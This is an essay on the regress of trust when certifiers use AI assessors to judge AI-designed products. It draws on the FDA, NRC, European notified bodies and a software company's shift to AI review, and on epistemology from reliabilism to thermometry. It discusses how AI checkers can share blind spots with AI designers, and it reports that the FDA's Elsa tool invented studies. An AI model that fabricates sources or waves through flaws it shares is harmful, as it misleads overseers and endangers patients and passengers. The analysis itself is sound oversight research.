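# When Certifiers Use AI to Assess What AI Designed: The Regress of Trust

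## What is the problem when certifiers use AI to judge what AI designed?

A certifier is any body, other than the maker, that decides whether a product, process or system meets stated requirements and vouches for the result. This includes regulators that license products, such as aviation authorities for aircraft software and nuclear regulators for reactors. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies, which member states designate, certify many medical devices. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), certification arose in finance, healthcare, food safety and other industries because the people who depend on a complex product cannot easily check it themselves.

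For most of that history people designed the product and other people reviewed it. AI systems now write code, design structures and draft the accompanying safety documents, and certifiers have started to consider using AI in their reviews. TÜV SÜD, a German notified body, has trained a tool called IDAS, and the notified body GMED is considering AI for its application portal, according to RAPS's *Euro Convergence experts share insights on AI for submissions conformity assessments*. AI appeals to certifiers because they have so much material to review. A developer of a safety-critical system usually submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers of such arguments, the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents.

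An AI designer is the AI system that produced the design, code, model or safety document being assessed. An AI assessor is an AI system whose findings, or lack of findings, a certifier uses in deciding on approval. If nobody can take the AI designer's work on trust, it is hard to see why anybody should trust the AI assessor's. Somebody or something has to vouch for the AI assessor, then for whatever vouched for it, and so on. This demand, which has no evident last step, is the regress of trust.

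### What a certifier does

Certifiers in very different industries share a vocabulary maintained by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines conformity assessment as showing that something meets specified requirements. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, even if it is incomplete or unwise.

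One example is a controller, the software that sets when a pump starts, how fast it runs, and when it stops. Work on it goes through five steps.

1. **Selection.** The certifier picks the standard that applies and plans what evidence to collect: source code, test records, perhaps a few finished units. Where it cannot examine everything it takes a representative sample, as ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's standards institute, explains.
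2. **Determination.** Someone establishes the facts. A laboratory blocks the pump's outlet and times how long the controller takes to shut the motor off; an inspector reads the code; an auditor looks at how the manufacturer handles changes.
3. **Review.** Someone considers whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient, which makes this a check on the checking.
4. **Decision.** The certifier concludes that the evidence has, or has not, demonstrated that the controller meets the requirements.
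5. **Attestation.** The certifier issues a statement to that effect, usually a certificate.

If the product or its production may change, certifiers repeat these steps at intervals, in what is called surveillance. The order of the steps looks stable, because ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft revision of a companion standard on certification schemes, keeps it.

An AI assessor fits most naturally into determination, the stage where assessors read the evidence. For software, that reading is most of the job. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, describes how notified bodies reasoned under the EU's former medical device rules that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the certifier has to judge the process that produced it. Evidence of a process consists largely of documents, which an AI designer can also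 write. A certifier could also use AI for the review step, which checks the determination, and then the review itself would need checking.

Accreditation bodies sit above certifiers and formally recognise that a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial. CEN and CENELEC's report describes accreditation as the last level of public control. Notified bodies also answer to a notifying authority, the public body that assesses and designates them, according to *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency. Certification therefore already has institutions that vouch for assessors when those assessors are people or organisations.

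All of these steps compare a product with a specification, the statement of what a design must do. A design can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous because the specification left something out. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, treats this as a separate problem from the quality of the checker, since a checker may apply a formal specification without error while the specification misses part of what the engineers meant. If the pump's specification omits blocked outlets, a flawless assessor will pass a controller that burns out the motor when the outlet is blocked.

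### The regress in steps

Suppose a certifier approves the pump controller because an AI assessor examined it and found no serious fault.

1. The approval rests on the AI assessor's result.
2. That result carries weight only if the AI assessor reliably detects serious faults.
3. The evidence that it does comes from a test it passed, or from a higher assessor that examined it.
4. A test carries weight only if its cases resemble the real work and its answer key is right. A higher assessor carries weight only if it can tell a good AI assessor from a bad one.
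5. Someone or something must vouch for the test or the higher assessor, and that voucher needs a test or a higher assessor of its own.

Such a chain can take three forms. It can stop at a check for which nobody demands further support. It can loop, as when one AI system grades the benchmark on which a second AI system earned the right to judge the first. Or it can continue without end, with every assessor assessed by another. Nobody can carry out an endless series of checks, so in practice a chain with no planned end stops wherever time or money runs out. A loop is harder to dismiss, since institutions that assess one another do catch some failures, and accreditation bodies work partly in this way. But if every member overlooks the same fault, repeating the checks will not reveal it.

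The remaining option is to stop the chain of vouching, and it matters where. An anchor is a check at which the chain can stop because the check's reliability does not rest on another AI system. Blocking the pump's outlet in the laboratory is a plausible anchor for whether this pump shuts off in this situation. Another candidate is a small program that applies fixed rules to a formal description of the controller. Tan trusts such a program because it can check whether an artefact has a formally stated property regardless of how a person or an AI system produced the artefact. The program's soundness still needs support from a mathematical proof or engineering evidence, so an anchor is not beyond doubt. But the doubt concerns a physical rig or a few pages of code, which people have long experience of examining.

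Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalizes the regress for the evaluation of AI models. He represents an evaluator by the distinctions it can draw between inputs, which limit what it can certify. Certifying that those distinctions are fine enough would take a sharper evaluator, which faces the same problem. With a finite set of inputs, a series of ever sharper evaluators reaches the sharpest possible one in finitely many steps. For Mahran, the problem is grounding, since each step relies on an evaluator whose adequacy nobody has certified, and an evaluator cannot confirm that a sharper one is right about distinctions that only the sharper one can draw.

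This is a preprint by a single author, and its result concerns abstract agents rather than certification. The result also leaves certifiers some room, because approving a pump controller doesn't require the best possible evaluator, only one that can tell controllers that stop on time from those that don't. But Mahran's argument does imply that adding layers of AI assessors cannot by itself establish that any of them is good enough.

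Human inspectors have always needed vouching for too, but the grounds for trusting them are different. A licensed engineer has been through the same training as other engineers, can explain a judgement to a colleague who would notice nonsense, and may lose the licence. The case for trusting an AI assessor rests much more heavily on test results, which are reliable only if the tests are good.

### Reporting a fault and clearing a design

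The regress is less of a problem when an AI assessor reports a specific fault that an engineer can check. Suppose it reports that the controller ignores the pressure sensor for two seconds after a restart. An engineer can read the code at that point, or restart the pump with the outlet blocked and watch. If the report is false, the engineer has lost an afternoon. Either way, the engineer's finding replaces the AI assessor's, so nobody has to know how reliable the AI assessor is in general or which company trained it.

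Now suppose the AI assessor reviews the same controller and reports no problems. If the certifier counts this as evidence that the controller is sound, the engineer has no specific claim to check. The only way to check the result directly is to search the whole design again, which is the work the AI assessor was supposed to save. So the certifier has to rely on the AI assessor's general reliability, and step 2 of the regress begins there. Mahran makes the related point that when an evaluator passes something, the result alone doesn't reveal whether that evaluator could draw the distinctions the task required.

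The same problem can affect the documents a developer submits. Safety engineers often list the ways a system can fail, and the effects of each, in a table called a failure modes and effects analysis. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, describes two such tables that look identical. For one, engineers thought through the failures themselves and used AI only for drafting and formatting, while for the other they accepted an AI-generated list without exploring further. An assessor who has only the tables cannot tell them apart, because the difference lies in the failures that nobody looked for.

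Tan proposes that when an organisation wants to release something an AI system produced and the evidence is insufficient, it should reject the result, use a fallback agreed in advance, or have an authorised person decide, and never accept the result by default. He tried this rule on a structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation had settled to a stable answer fell short of the standard he had set beforehand, so he did not record a pass and referred the stress criteria to engineering judgement. The study is small and Tan ran it on his own framework, but it shows how a real workflow can avoid treating missing evidence as a pass.

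A certifier can easily go from using AI to report faults to using it to clear designs without noticing. It may adopt an AI assessor only as an extra check, with its human reviewers reading as much as before, so that a finding of no fault changes nothing. If the reviewers then start to skim the files in which the AI assessor found no fault, they are treating that result as evidence, even though no procedure has changed. A pass can also come with something to check, such as a formal proof that a small program can verify, and then it is more than an absence of reported faults.

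### A thousand pump controllers

In an invented example, an AI system designs 1,000 pump controllers a year, each for a different customer, and 100 of them have a serious fault. A certifier uses an AI assessor to examine all 1,000. The assessor passes 5% of the faulty controllers as sound (its miss rate) and rejects 10% of the sound ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
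| AI assessor passes | 5 | 810 | 815 |
| AI assessor rejects | 95 | 90 | 185 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 815 controllers that pass, 5 are faulty, or about 0.6%. In general, if a share *p* of designs is faulty, the miss rate is *m* and the false alarm rate is *a*, the faulty share among the passes is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)), which here is 0.005 / 0.815. Without an assessor, 10% would be faulty, so on these assumptions the AI assessor helps a great deal.

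Engineers can work through the 185 rejections, separate the 95 real faults from the 90 false alarms, and learn how often the AI assessor raises false alarms. Five of the 815 passes are also wrong, but nothing in the files shows which five.

The calculation assumes that the AI assessor misses 5% of real faults, as it did in testing. But the controllers' actual faults may be harder to detect than the ones in the test. For instance, an assessor that shares blind spots with the AI designer would do worse on this designer's faults than on a general test. If the true miss rate is 20%, then 20 faulty controllers pass instead of 5, and the faulty share of those that pass rises to about 2.4%.

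The certifier would have trouble noticing. Total passes would rise from 815 to 830, but they would also reach about 830 if a slightly better AI designer produced 82 faulty controllers in the year instead of 100 and the miss rate stayed at 5%. The first case puts 20 dangerous controllers on the market, compared with 4 in the second. The example also understates the difficulty by fixing the number of faulty designs at 100, because a real certifier does not know that number.

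A recent engineering project shows how thin the evidence behind a miss rate can be. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. An automated reviewer inside the system scores each candidate on capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life, and stops the search when a candidate scores at least 85 with no dimension below 60. The team calibrated the reviewer on 11 real floating wind projects. On those projects, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.717 with separate scores based on published classification rules, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The team then sent only the best candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society. After three rounds of questions and some refinement of the design, the society granted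 Approval in Principle, which is a concept-stage approval.

Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the automated reviewer is a "faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment", and propose to explore thousands of further candidates with it. They would use it only for screening and leave detailed design, fabrication inspection and final approval to later stages. Even for screening, the inference is weak. If nine in ten of the designs that clear the threshold would fail the society's review, a single submission would still have a one in ten chance of passing. To estimate the automated reviewer's miss rate, the team would have to give it designs that the society had rejected, or would reject, and count how many it passes.

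## How much do certifiers already rely on AI?

The automated reviewer in the wind turbine project belonged to the design team. Certifiers now have AI tools of their own and can rely on them lightly or heavily. When a tool gives administrative help, it finds, compares or redacts documents while people do the assessing. When it supports a decision, it produces information relevant to the verdict, such as a summary of a trial's side effects or a list of factories to inspect first. A certifier delegates a decision when the tool's output takes effect without a person deciding.

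By their own accounts, the US drug regulator, the US nuclear regulator and several European notified bodies use AI for administrative help and some decision support. None has announced that it lets AI decide approvals, and some say that people make those decisions. Most of these accounts are press releases, conference talks and interviews, which are better evidence of what the tools are for than of how well they work.

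### Medicines and devices in the United States

In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, a generative AI tool for all its staff, after a pilot with its scientific reviewers. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, lists Elsa's first uses: summarising reports of side effects, comparing labels, reviewing clinical trial protocols and identifying priority targets for inspection. The last two supported decisions from the start. Some early users welcomed Elsa's immediate help with routine tasks, while others found that it invented studies or misrepresented research.

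In December 2025 the FDA added agentic tools, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Staff may use them for meeting management, premarket product reviews, and "review validation", a term the FDA did not define in its announcement. If it means checking a finished review, AI has moved from determination into the review step.

Use is voluntary and seems to be wide. According to the FDA's internal data, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa in December 2025. In April 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals, according to *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A reviewer who uses AI to tidy an email counts the same in these figures as one who uses it to summarize a pivotal trial, so neither figure shows how much of an approval rests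 on AI.

The larger change came in May 2026, when the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's application and submission sources. Staff used to upload documents into each chat, but can now query the agency's data through Elsa. Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who needs earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, trial evidence and malfunction reports. Reviewers used to collect these from several systems.

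This looks like administrative help, and the FDA has reason to want it. Officials at the Food and Drug Law Institute's 2026 conference estimated that staff had spent about half their time gathering the information they needed for reviews, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, another law firm's account. But a reviewer who searches with Elsa sees what it returns, so if it misses a cluster of malfunction reports, the reviewer has relied on a lack of findings without asking for an assessment.

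The FDA says that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, that would mean repeating every search, so staff probably check only what Elsa gives them. Such checks would catch an invented study but miss an omitted report. The announcement didn't include an error rate or describe the checking. In BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School said that people are rarely flawless at spotting a language model's errors. Officials at the law conference gave an accuracy figure of 98%, but it was for redacting confidential material from documents released to the public.

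At the same conference, officials said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today but would not rule out its doing so in future, Hogan Lovells reports. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, also said that AI was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a pilot programme of one-day inspections. Of the FDA's announced uses, this one comes closest to having AI clear something. People still carry out the inspections, but one day gives them little time to discover that a plant was wrongly classified as low risk.

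These plans may change. By July 2026, turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). In November, a Senate committee scheduled a vote on a nominee for commissioner, RAPS's *This Week* reports, so the assurances given in May come from an earlier leadership. The FDA (2026) still describes its internal tools as help for employees, though under an executive order it now calls them "super intelligence".

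### Nuclear licensing

The most striking demonstration in the nuclear industry came from the applicants' side. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, had converted an existing safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor from the form the department requires for demonstration reactors into the form the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for commercial ones. The resulting 208-page document was equivalent to sections of a licence application. The conversion took one day, while a team usually needs four to six weeks. The tool also listed information that a complete application would still need.

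An expert then evaluated the output for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and the department reports that it showed "quality, rigor, and depth". The department doesn't report how many errors the expert found or how long the evaluation took. Checking may take weeks after a day of drafting, so the test gives little evidence of the total time saved, and even less of whether a regulator would accept the result. The department's next step is an AI agent that evaluates AI-generated documents against the NRC's guidance before they go to the regulator, along with a scoring scheme that grades confidence in the tool's work.

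Some developers already use AI this way on real projects. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bill Gates, founder of the reactor company TerraPower, told visitors to its site in Kemmerer, Wyoming, that the company was using AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate the same reactor, told the publication that AI gets a user perhaps 70 to 90% of the way, and that an expert has to check the result and remains responsible for it.

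The NRC has moved more cautiously. Its first generative tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI, has used the agency's documents to answer staff questions since August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (March 2026) found that most other uses were still pilots. Two of them directly involve reviews. According to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, staff were trying generative AI on an application for a new uranium enrichment facility and using a Microsoft chatbot to research precedents and compare documents. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) also described plans to use AI in acceptance reviews, which establish whether an application is complete enough to examine.

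In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). AI's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. The NRC finished its safety evaluation for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 18 months instead of the planned 27, but it was also working under an executive order that set deadlines of 18 months for new reactors and 12 for licence renewals, and it had reorganised how its teams work. When the agency listed its completed reviews in December 2025, it put the AI pilots under work in progress and credited none of the time saved to them. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, has since described success as inspectors spending less time on administration and reviewers finding information faster, without harm to the independence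 of decisions (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*).

A proposal from Argonne National Laboratory would go further, by having AI agents for the NRC and for applicants settle routine exchanges through a common protocol. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed more than 1,200 documents from the files of advanced reactor applications and concluded that 95% of the exchanges between the two sides were routine, in that they involved no issue that blocked the review. He projects an outcome of 15 months and $28 million, compared with 7 years and $500 million for the NuScale reactor around 2020. He also projects 65% less time and up to 77% less labour. Fifteen months is 82% less than seven years, so the two time estimates presumably start from different baselines. Both are the proposers' own projections.

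The safety of such a protocol would depend largely on who decides which questions are routine. The agents only relay messages if a person sorts the questions, but an agent that sorts them itself decides which safety questions people see, which is already a small delegated decision.

### Notified bodies in Europe

European certifiers' AI tools do simpler work than the discussion around them suggests. At a May 2026 panel in Lisbon, described by Al-Faruque (2026) in *Euro Convergence*, Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said that the firm's IDAS tool, trained on files from volunteer manufacturers, is most valuable for simple work. It checks whether a file is complete, compares blocks of text for consistency and recognises references to standards. Fischer insisted that people must base their decisions on the documents themselves, never on a model's summary.

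GMED, a notified body, chose to build its online application portal before deciding where to use AI in it. Its representative, Tom Patten, said GMED was looking for ways to examine manufacturers' data without moving them out of the manufacturers' systems, partly for security, and that this would take longer. RAPS reports that Suzanne Halliday of BSI, another notified body, said she does not trust AI yet and still has to read the files herself.

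Certifiers may also use AI beyond their official tools. Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who moderated the Lisbon panel, said he can tell when auditors have adopted AI because they suddenly ask more questions, and more polished ones. This is only his impression, but it is plausible, since anyone can open an AI tool in a browser.

TÜV SÜD is also considering direct exchange between its AI system and a manufacturer's. Vollebregt imagines both sides running AI systems that handle administrative matters, pass the harder ones to people and sign off on the simpler ones themselves. Letting AI systems sign off would be delegation, and current rules leave little room for it. He described the rules as built on the qualification of people, with qualified staff approving all findings and decisions. When an audience member asked who is responsible for an error that a manufacturer's AI system wrote and a notified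 body missed, he said it was the people who decided what went into the submission. Assigning liability this way doesn't make the error easier to find.

Vendors are pressing certifiers to use more AI. In October 2026 Conformo.ai launched a platform that screens a manufacturer's whole file on arrival, lists possible failures to meet requirements and drafts the assessment report. In its press release, *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), the company claims 21.2% less time per technical assessment and 5.8% more assessments per team. If reviewers' time were the only limit, the time saved would allow about 27% more assessments. A likely reason for the gap is that, according to the release, an assessment takes six to ten weeks of reviewer time and most of the remaining months go to questions sent back and forth.

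An early check for missing sections could shorten the wait considerably while leaving the judgement to people. Conformo.ai says that a qualified assessor reviews each finding it suggests. But it also promises to raise every deficiency in a single round, which encourages reviewers to assume that any requirement it did not flag has been met.

### More to review, fewer reviewers

Certifiers were short of people before AI made submissions easy to write. Conformo.ai's release reports a queue of more than 15,000 applications across 51 notified bodies for medical devices, roughly 300 each. It also cites a European Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said a product certificate takes more than 13 months. Conformo.ai is a vendor with an interest in a long queue, but the notified bodies complain of it too. Their association, Team-NB, warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively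 hinder" the EU's AI Act, which will require them to assess some high-risk AI systems (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). A month later, an expert quoted by RAPS (2025) pointed out that no notified bodies existed yet for that law.

The American regulators have lost staff. Athni reports that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) found the agency still shorthanded in November 2026. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the departures at the NRC included the most senior and experienced people. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more.

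Applicants, meanwhile, can write faster. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that the AI tool AutoIND cut first-drafting time by about 97% for documents in applications to start human drug trials. People still have to finish these drafts, so the flow of applications will grow much less than drafting speed.

The best evidence of what happens when output grows faster than reviewers can check it comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked for accepted changes per engineer to double within a year with the use of AI.

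The team estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person began using AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Under the team's stricter model, the estimated effect by April 2026 was to multiply output by about 1.5. The figures on review are simpler because they track the whole company over time.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
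|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

By the end of the period, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were now 310, and the number that no person had reviewed had risen from about 11 to about 99. People wrote comments on more pull requests than before, up from about 39 to about 65, but they could not keep up with the increase, and automated review took over much of the rest. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which is full delegation.

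He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They warn that these measures miss many defects and outages, and that problems may build up slowly. They call their estimates an upper bound because the company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

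This company can undo a bad change, while a regulator may have to recall a device from patients. The company was also free to rewrite its own review rules. Certifiers, unlike a company chasing a monthly target, have been able to let their queue grow, but that is becoming harder. The executive order already sets deadlines for the NRC. According to Conformo.ai's release, an EU regulation will set maximum times for device assessments from 25 February 2027 and limit how often a notified body may stop the clock to ask a manufacturer questions.

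## Can a chain of checkers justify an approval at all?

A certifier with a long queue and a legal deadline has strong practical reasons to count an AI assessor's clean result as evidence. Whether it is evidence depends on whether there is good reason to trust the assessor, and philosophers have argued about such chains of justification for about two thousand years. The Greek sceptic Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century CE, challenged anyone who claimed to know something by asking for a reason, then for a reason for that reason, and so on. The answers must either stop at a claim with no support, return to a claim already made, or go on forever. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, and a certifier's chain of vouching faces the same three possibilities.

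Foundationalists hold that the chain of support stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, and that all other beliefs rest on these. A foundationalist certifier would trace the approval of a pump controller back to a test in which an engineer blocked the outlet and watched the motor stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the philosopher Laurence BonJour objects with a dilemma. If the chain ends in a claim, such as "the motor stopped after 1.8 seconds", one can ask what supports that claim. Perhaps the stopwatch runs slow, or customers will get a different software version. If the chain ends only in an event, such as the motor falling silent, the event needs no support but cannot serve as a reason for anything.

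BonJour argues against the idea that some beliefs need no further reason. An anchor can leave some doubt, as long as engineers know how to investigate it, so it does not have to be such a belief.

Coherentists reject the picture of a chain and hold that a belief is justified when it belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. A coherentist certifier would approve the controller because the AI assessor's review, the simulation, the maker's test records and the field reports on earlier models all fit together. Most real approvals look something like this. The standard objection is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and all be false. Agreement is evidence only if the items could have disagreed, and if one AI system wrote the controller, the simulation and the test plan, the three will probably agree whether or not the pump is safe.

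Infinitists, such as Peter Klein, accept an endless series of reasons. A certifier could do something similar by promising another check whenever anyone asks for one. But if another AI assessor does each check, that assessor's availability doesn't show how good it is.

### Reliable, or known to be reliable

These replies share the assumption that a person who holds a belief must have a reason for it, and a reason for that reason. Reliabilists reject this. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. The believer doesn't also have to be justified in thinking the process reliable, so the regress never begins, as Olsson points out. The standard example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones with great accuracy but has no idea how. Many people would say that the chicken-sexer knows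 which chicks are male.

On this view, if an AI assessor in fact misses only 1% of serious faults, the certifier's belief that a controller is sound is justified even if nobody has tested the assessor.

Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a man called Truetemp. Surgeons implant an accurate thermometer in his head without telling him, and it feeds temperatures directly into his thoughts. He is always right about the temperature but has no idea why. To many philosophers, he seems to be believing blindly rather than knowing the temperature. A certifier that installs a vendor's tool without testing it, and happens to pick a good one, is in the same position.

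Goldman later separated two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified if the process behind it is reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community considers the process reliable and the believer has no reason to doubt it. A certifier can also have one without the other. Relying on an excellent AI assessor that nobody has tested would give strong justification but not weak. If the whole industry trusted a poor assessor, a certifier who relied on it would have only weak justification, and the assessor's mistakes would harm patients or passengers.

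Certification requires both a reliable assessment and grounds for believing it is reliable. A certificate exists for people who cannot check the product, so the certifier has to give them grounds for accepting it. A certifier that chose a reliable tool by luck cannot give them those grounds. In one of Goldman's theories, people sort processes into approved and disapproved ones, then judge particular beliefs by that list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this "approved-list reliabilism". Accreditation works in much the same way. Such a list explains why people accept a certificate, but it does not establish whether they are right to.

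Reliabilism also faces the generality problem. Reliability belongs to a type of process, and every review belongs to many types. Suppose that an AI assessor misses 5% of the faults in all controllers but 20% of those in code from one particular AI designer. Both rates apply to a review of a controller from that designer, and philosophers have no accepted rule for choosing between them. A certifier would be wise to use the rate for the narrowest class for which it has enough cases, which here is 20%.

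### An instrument that confirms its own readings

If the certifier has to know that its AI assessor is reliable, it may be tempted to take a shortcut like the one in Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne's fuel gauge is very reliable, but she has no evidence of this. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times without finding a mistake, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

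Every step comes from a reliable process, so a simple reliabilist must accept that Roxanne now knows her gauge is reliable. Almost everyone thinks she has learned nothing about its reliability, because she never looked in the tank.

No certifier would openly rely on an AI assessor's own judgment as evidence that the assessor is reliable, but it could easily do so by accident. For example, the vendor might grade the assessor against an answer key written by an earlier version of the same model. The certifier might also cite the lack of known faults in designs the assessor cleared, when nobody has examined those designs since. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this kind of reasoning to judging whether a man is honest by asking him.

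Stewart Cohen showed that the problem, which he calls the problem of easy knowledge, affects reliabilism and any other theory on which a source can give knowledge before one knows that the source is reliable. Requiring proof of reliability first would keep knowledge from being too easy, but could make it impossible. To know that a source is reliable, one must know that some of its results are true, which requires another source whose reliability one must already have established. Eventually the sources run out and the argument becomes circular.

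William Alston concluded that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without using them somewhere in the argument. This is a deep problem for everyone, not just certifiers, but it doesn't justify trusting an AI assessor without an independent check. People can't independently check perception as a whole, but they can check an AI assessor's verdict on a pump by running the pump. Alston also saw that a track record a source compiles for itself proves very little, because a believer in crystal balls could compile one too.

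Several philosophers trace Roxanne's mistake to what some of them call a "No Lose Investigation", one that could never have counted against the thing under test. Certifiers can therefore ask of any evidence about an AI assessor whether it would look different if the assessor were bad. Goldman points out that we would notice if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, because what we saw would keep contradicting itself, but we might never notice if it were systematically wrong. Likewise, a certifier that runs an AI assessor five times on the same controller will catch one that is guessing, but not one that overlooks the same timing fault every time.

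### Gravitational waves and the experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found a similar circle in working laboratories. In *The experimenters' regress*, Godin and Gingras (2002) summarise his thesis that only good instruments produce facts, yet scientists can recognise an instrument as good only if it produces facts. His best-known case is the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large metal bars were picking them up. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the others had built worse detectors. To decide which, physicists needed to know whether there were any waves to pick up, which was what the detectors were meant to establish.

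The dispute nonetheless ended around 1975 for everyone but Weber and his supporters. In the summaries of his papers at Cardiff University, Collins describes the negative results as ambiguous in themselves, since a detector that registered nothing could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. In his account, Richard Garwin published the first flat denial, and others then wrote just as firmly. For Collins, then, it took agreement among people to break the circle, because the instruments alone could not.

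The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can escape the regress through calibration. They feed a detector a surrogate signal of known size and see whether it responds. Weber's critics did this by driving the bars with electrostatic pulses. They also had other reasons to doubt Weber, who had claimed simultaneous signals in two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. That error was one of the reasons for the verdict in Nautilus that his critics' results were far more credible than his own.

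Collins answers that an electrostatic pulse is not a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the pulses as a substitute. Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, considers the episode unusual because in most experiments the substitute is not in serious doubt.

Both points apply to certifiers. Seeded faults are surrogate signals for an AI assessor, and they break the circle only to the extent that they resemble the faults AI designers really make. Certifiers have one advantage over Weber's critics, which is decades of recalls and accident reports that document real faults. Nobody in 1975 had a confirmed gravitational wave to compare with the pulses. This advantage shrinks as new designs become less like the ones in those records.

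Collins also studied people building a new type of laser and found no such trouble there, because everyone could tell whether a laser was working. A pump that must stop when its outlet is blocked is like the laser. A reactor safety system that has to work once in ten thousand years is more like the gravitational wave detector, since almost nobody will ever see whether the verdict on it was right.

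### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

Thermometry is the most encouraging precedent, because people built trustworthy thermometers without a trustworthy one to start from. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, according to NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang's book on this history.

The natural remedy was to mark every thermometer at fixed points, such as the temperature at which water boils. But according to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers of the 1770s still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and then the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually found that steam at a standard pressure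 was a steadier reference than the water itself. A certifier's collection of "known sound" designs could similarly seem a reliable reference until somebody examines the designs under untried conditions.

Agreement at the fixed points did not bring agreement between them. Chang gives figures for three liquids, which other lecture notes from NYU reproduce.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
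| 0°C | 0°C | 0°C |
| 25°C | 22°C | 5°C |
| 50°C | 44°C | 26°C |
| 75°C | 70°C | 57°C |
| 100°C | 100°C | 100°C |

To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would need a thermometer already known to be right. The regress of trust is similar, because checking an AI assessor would require a checker already known to be reliable.

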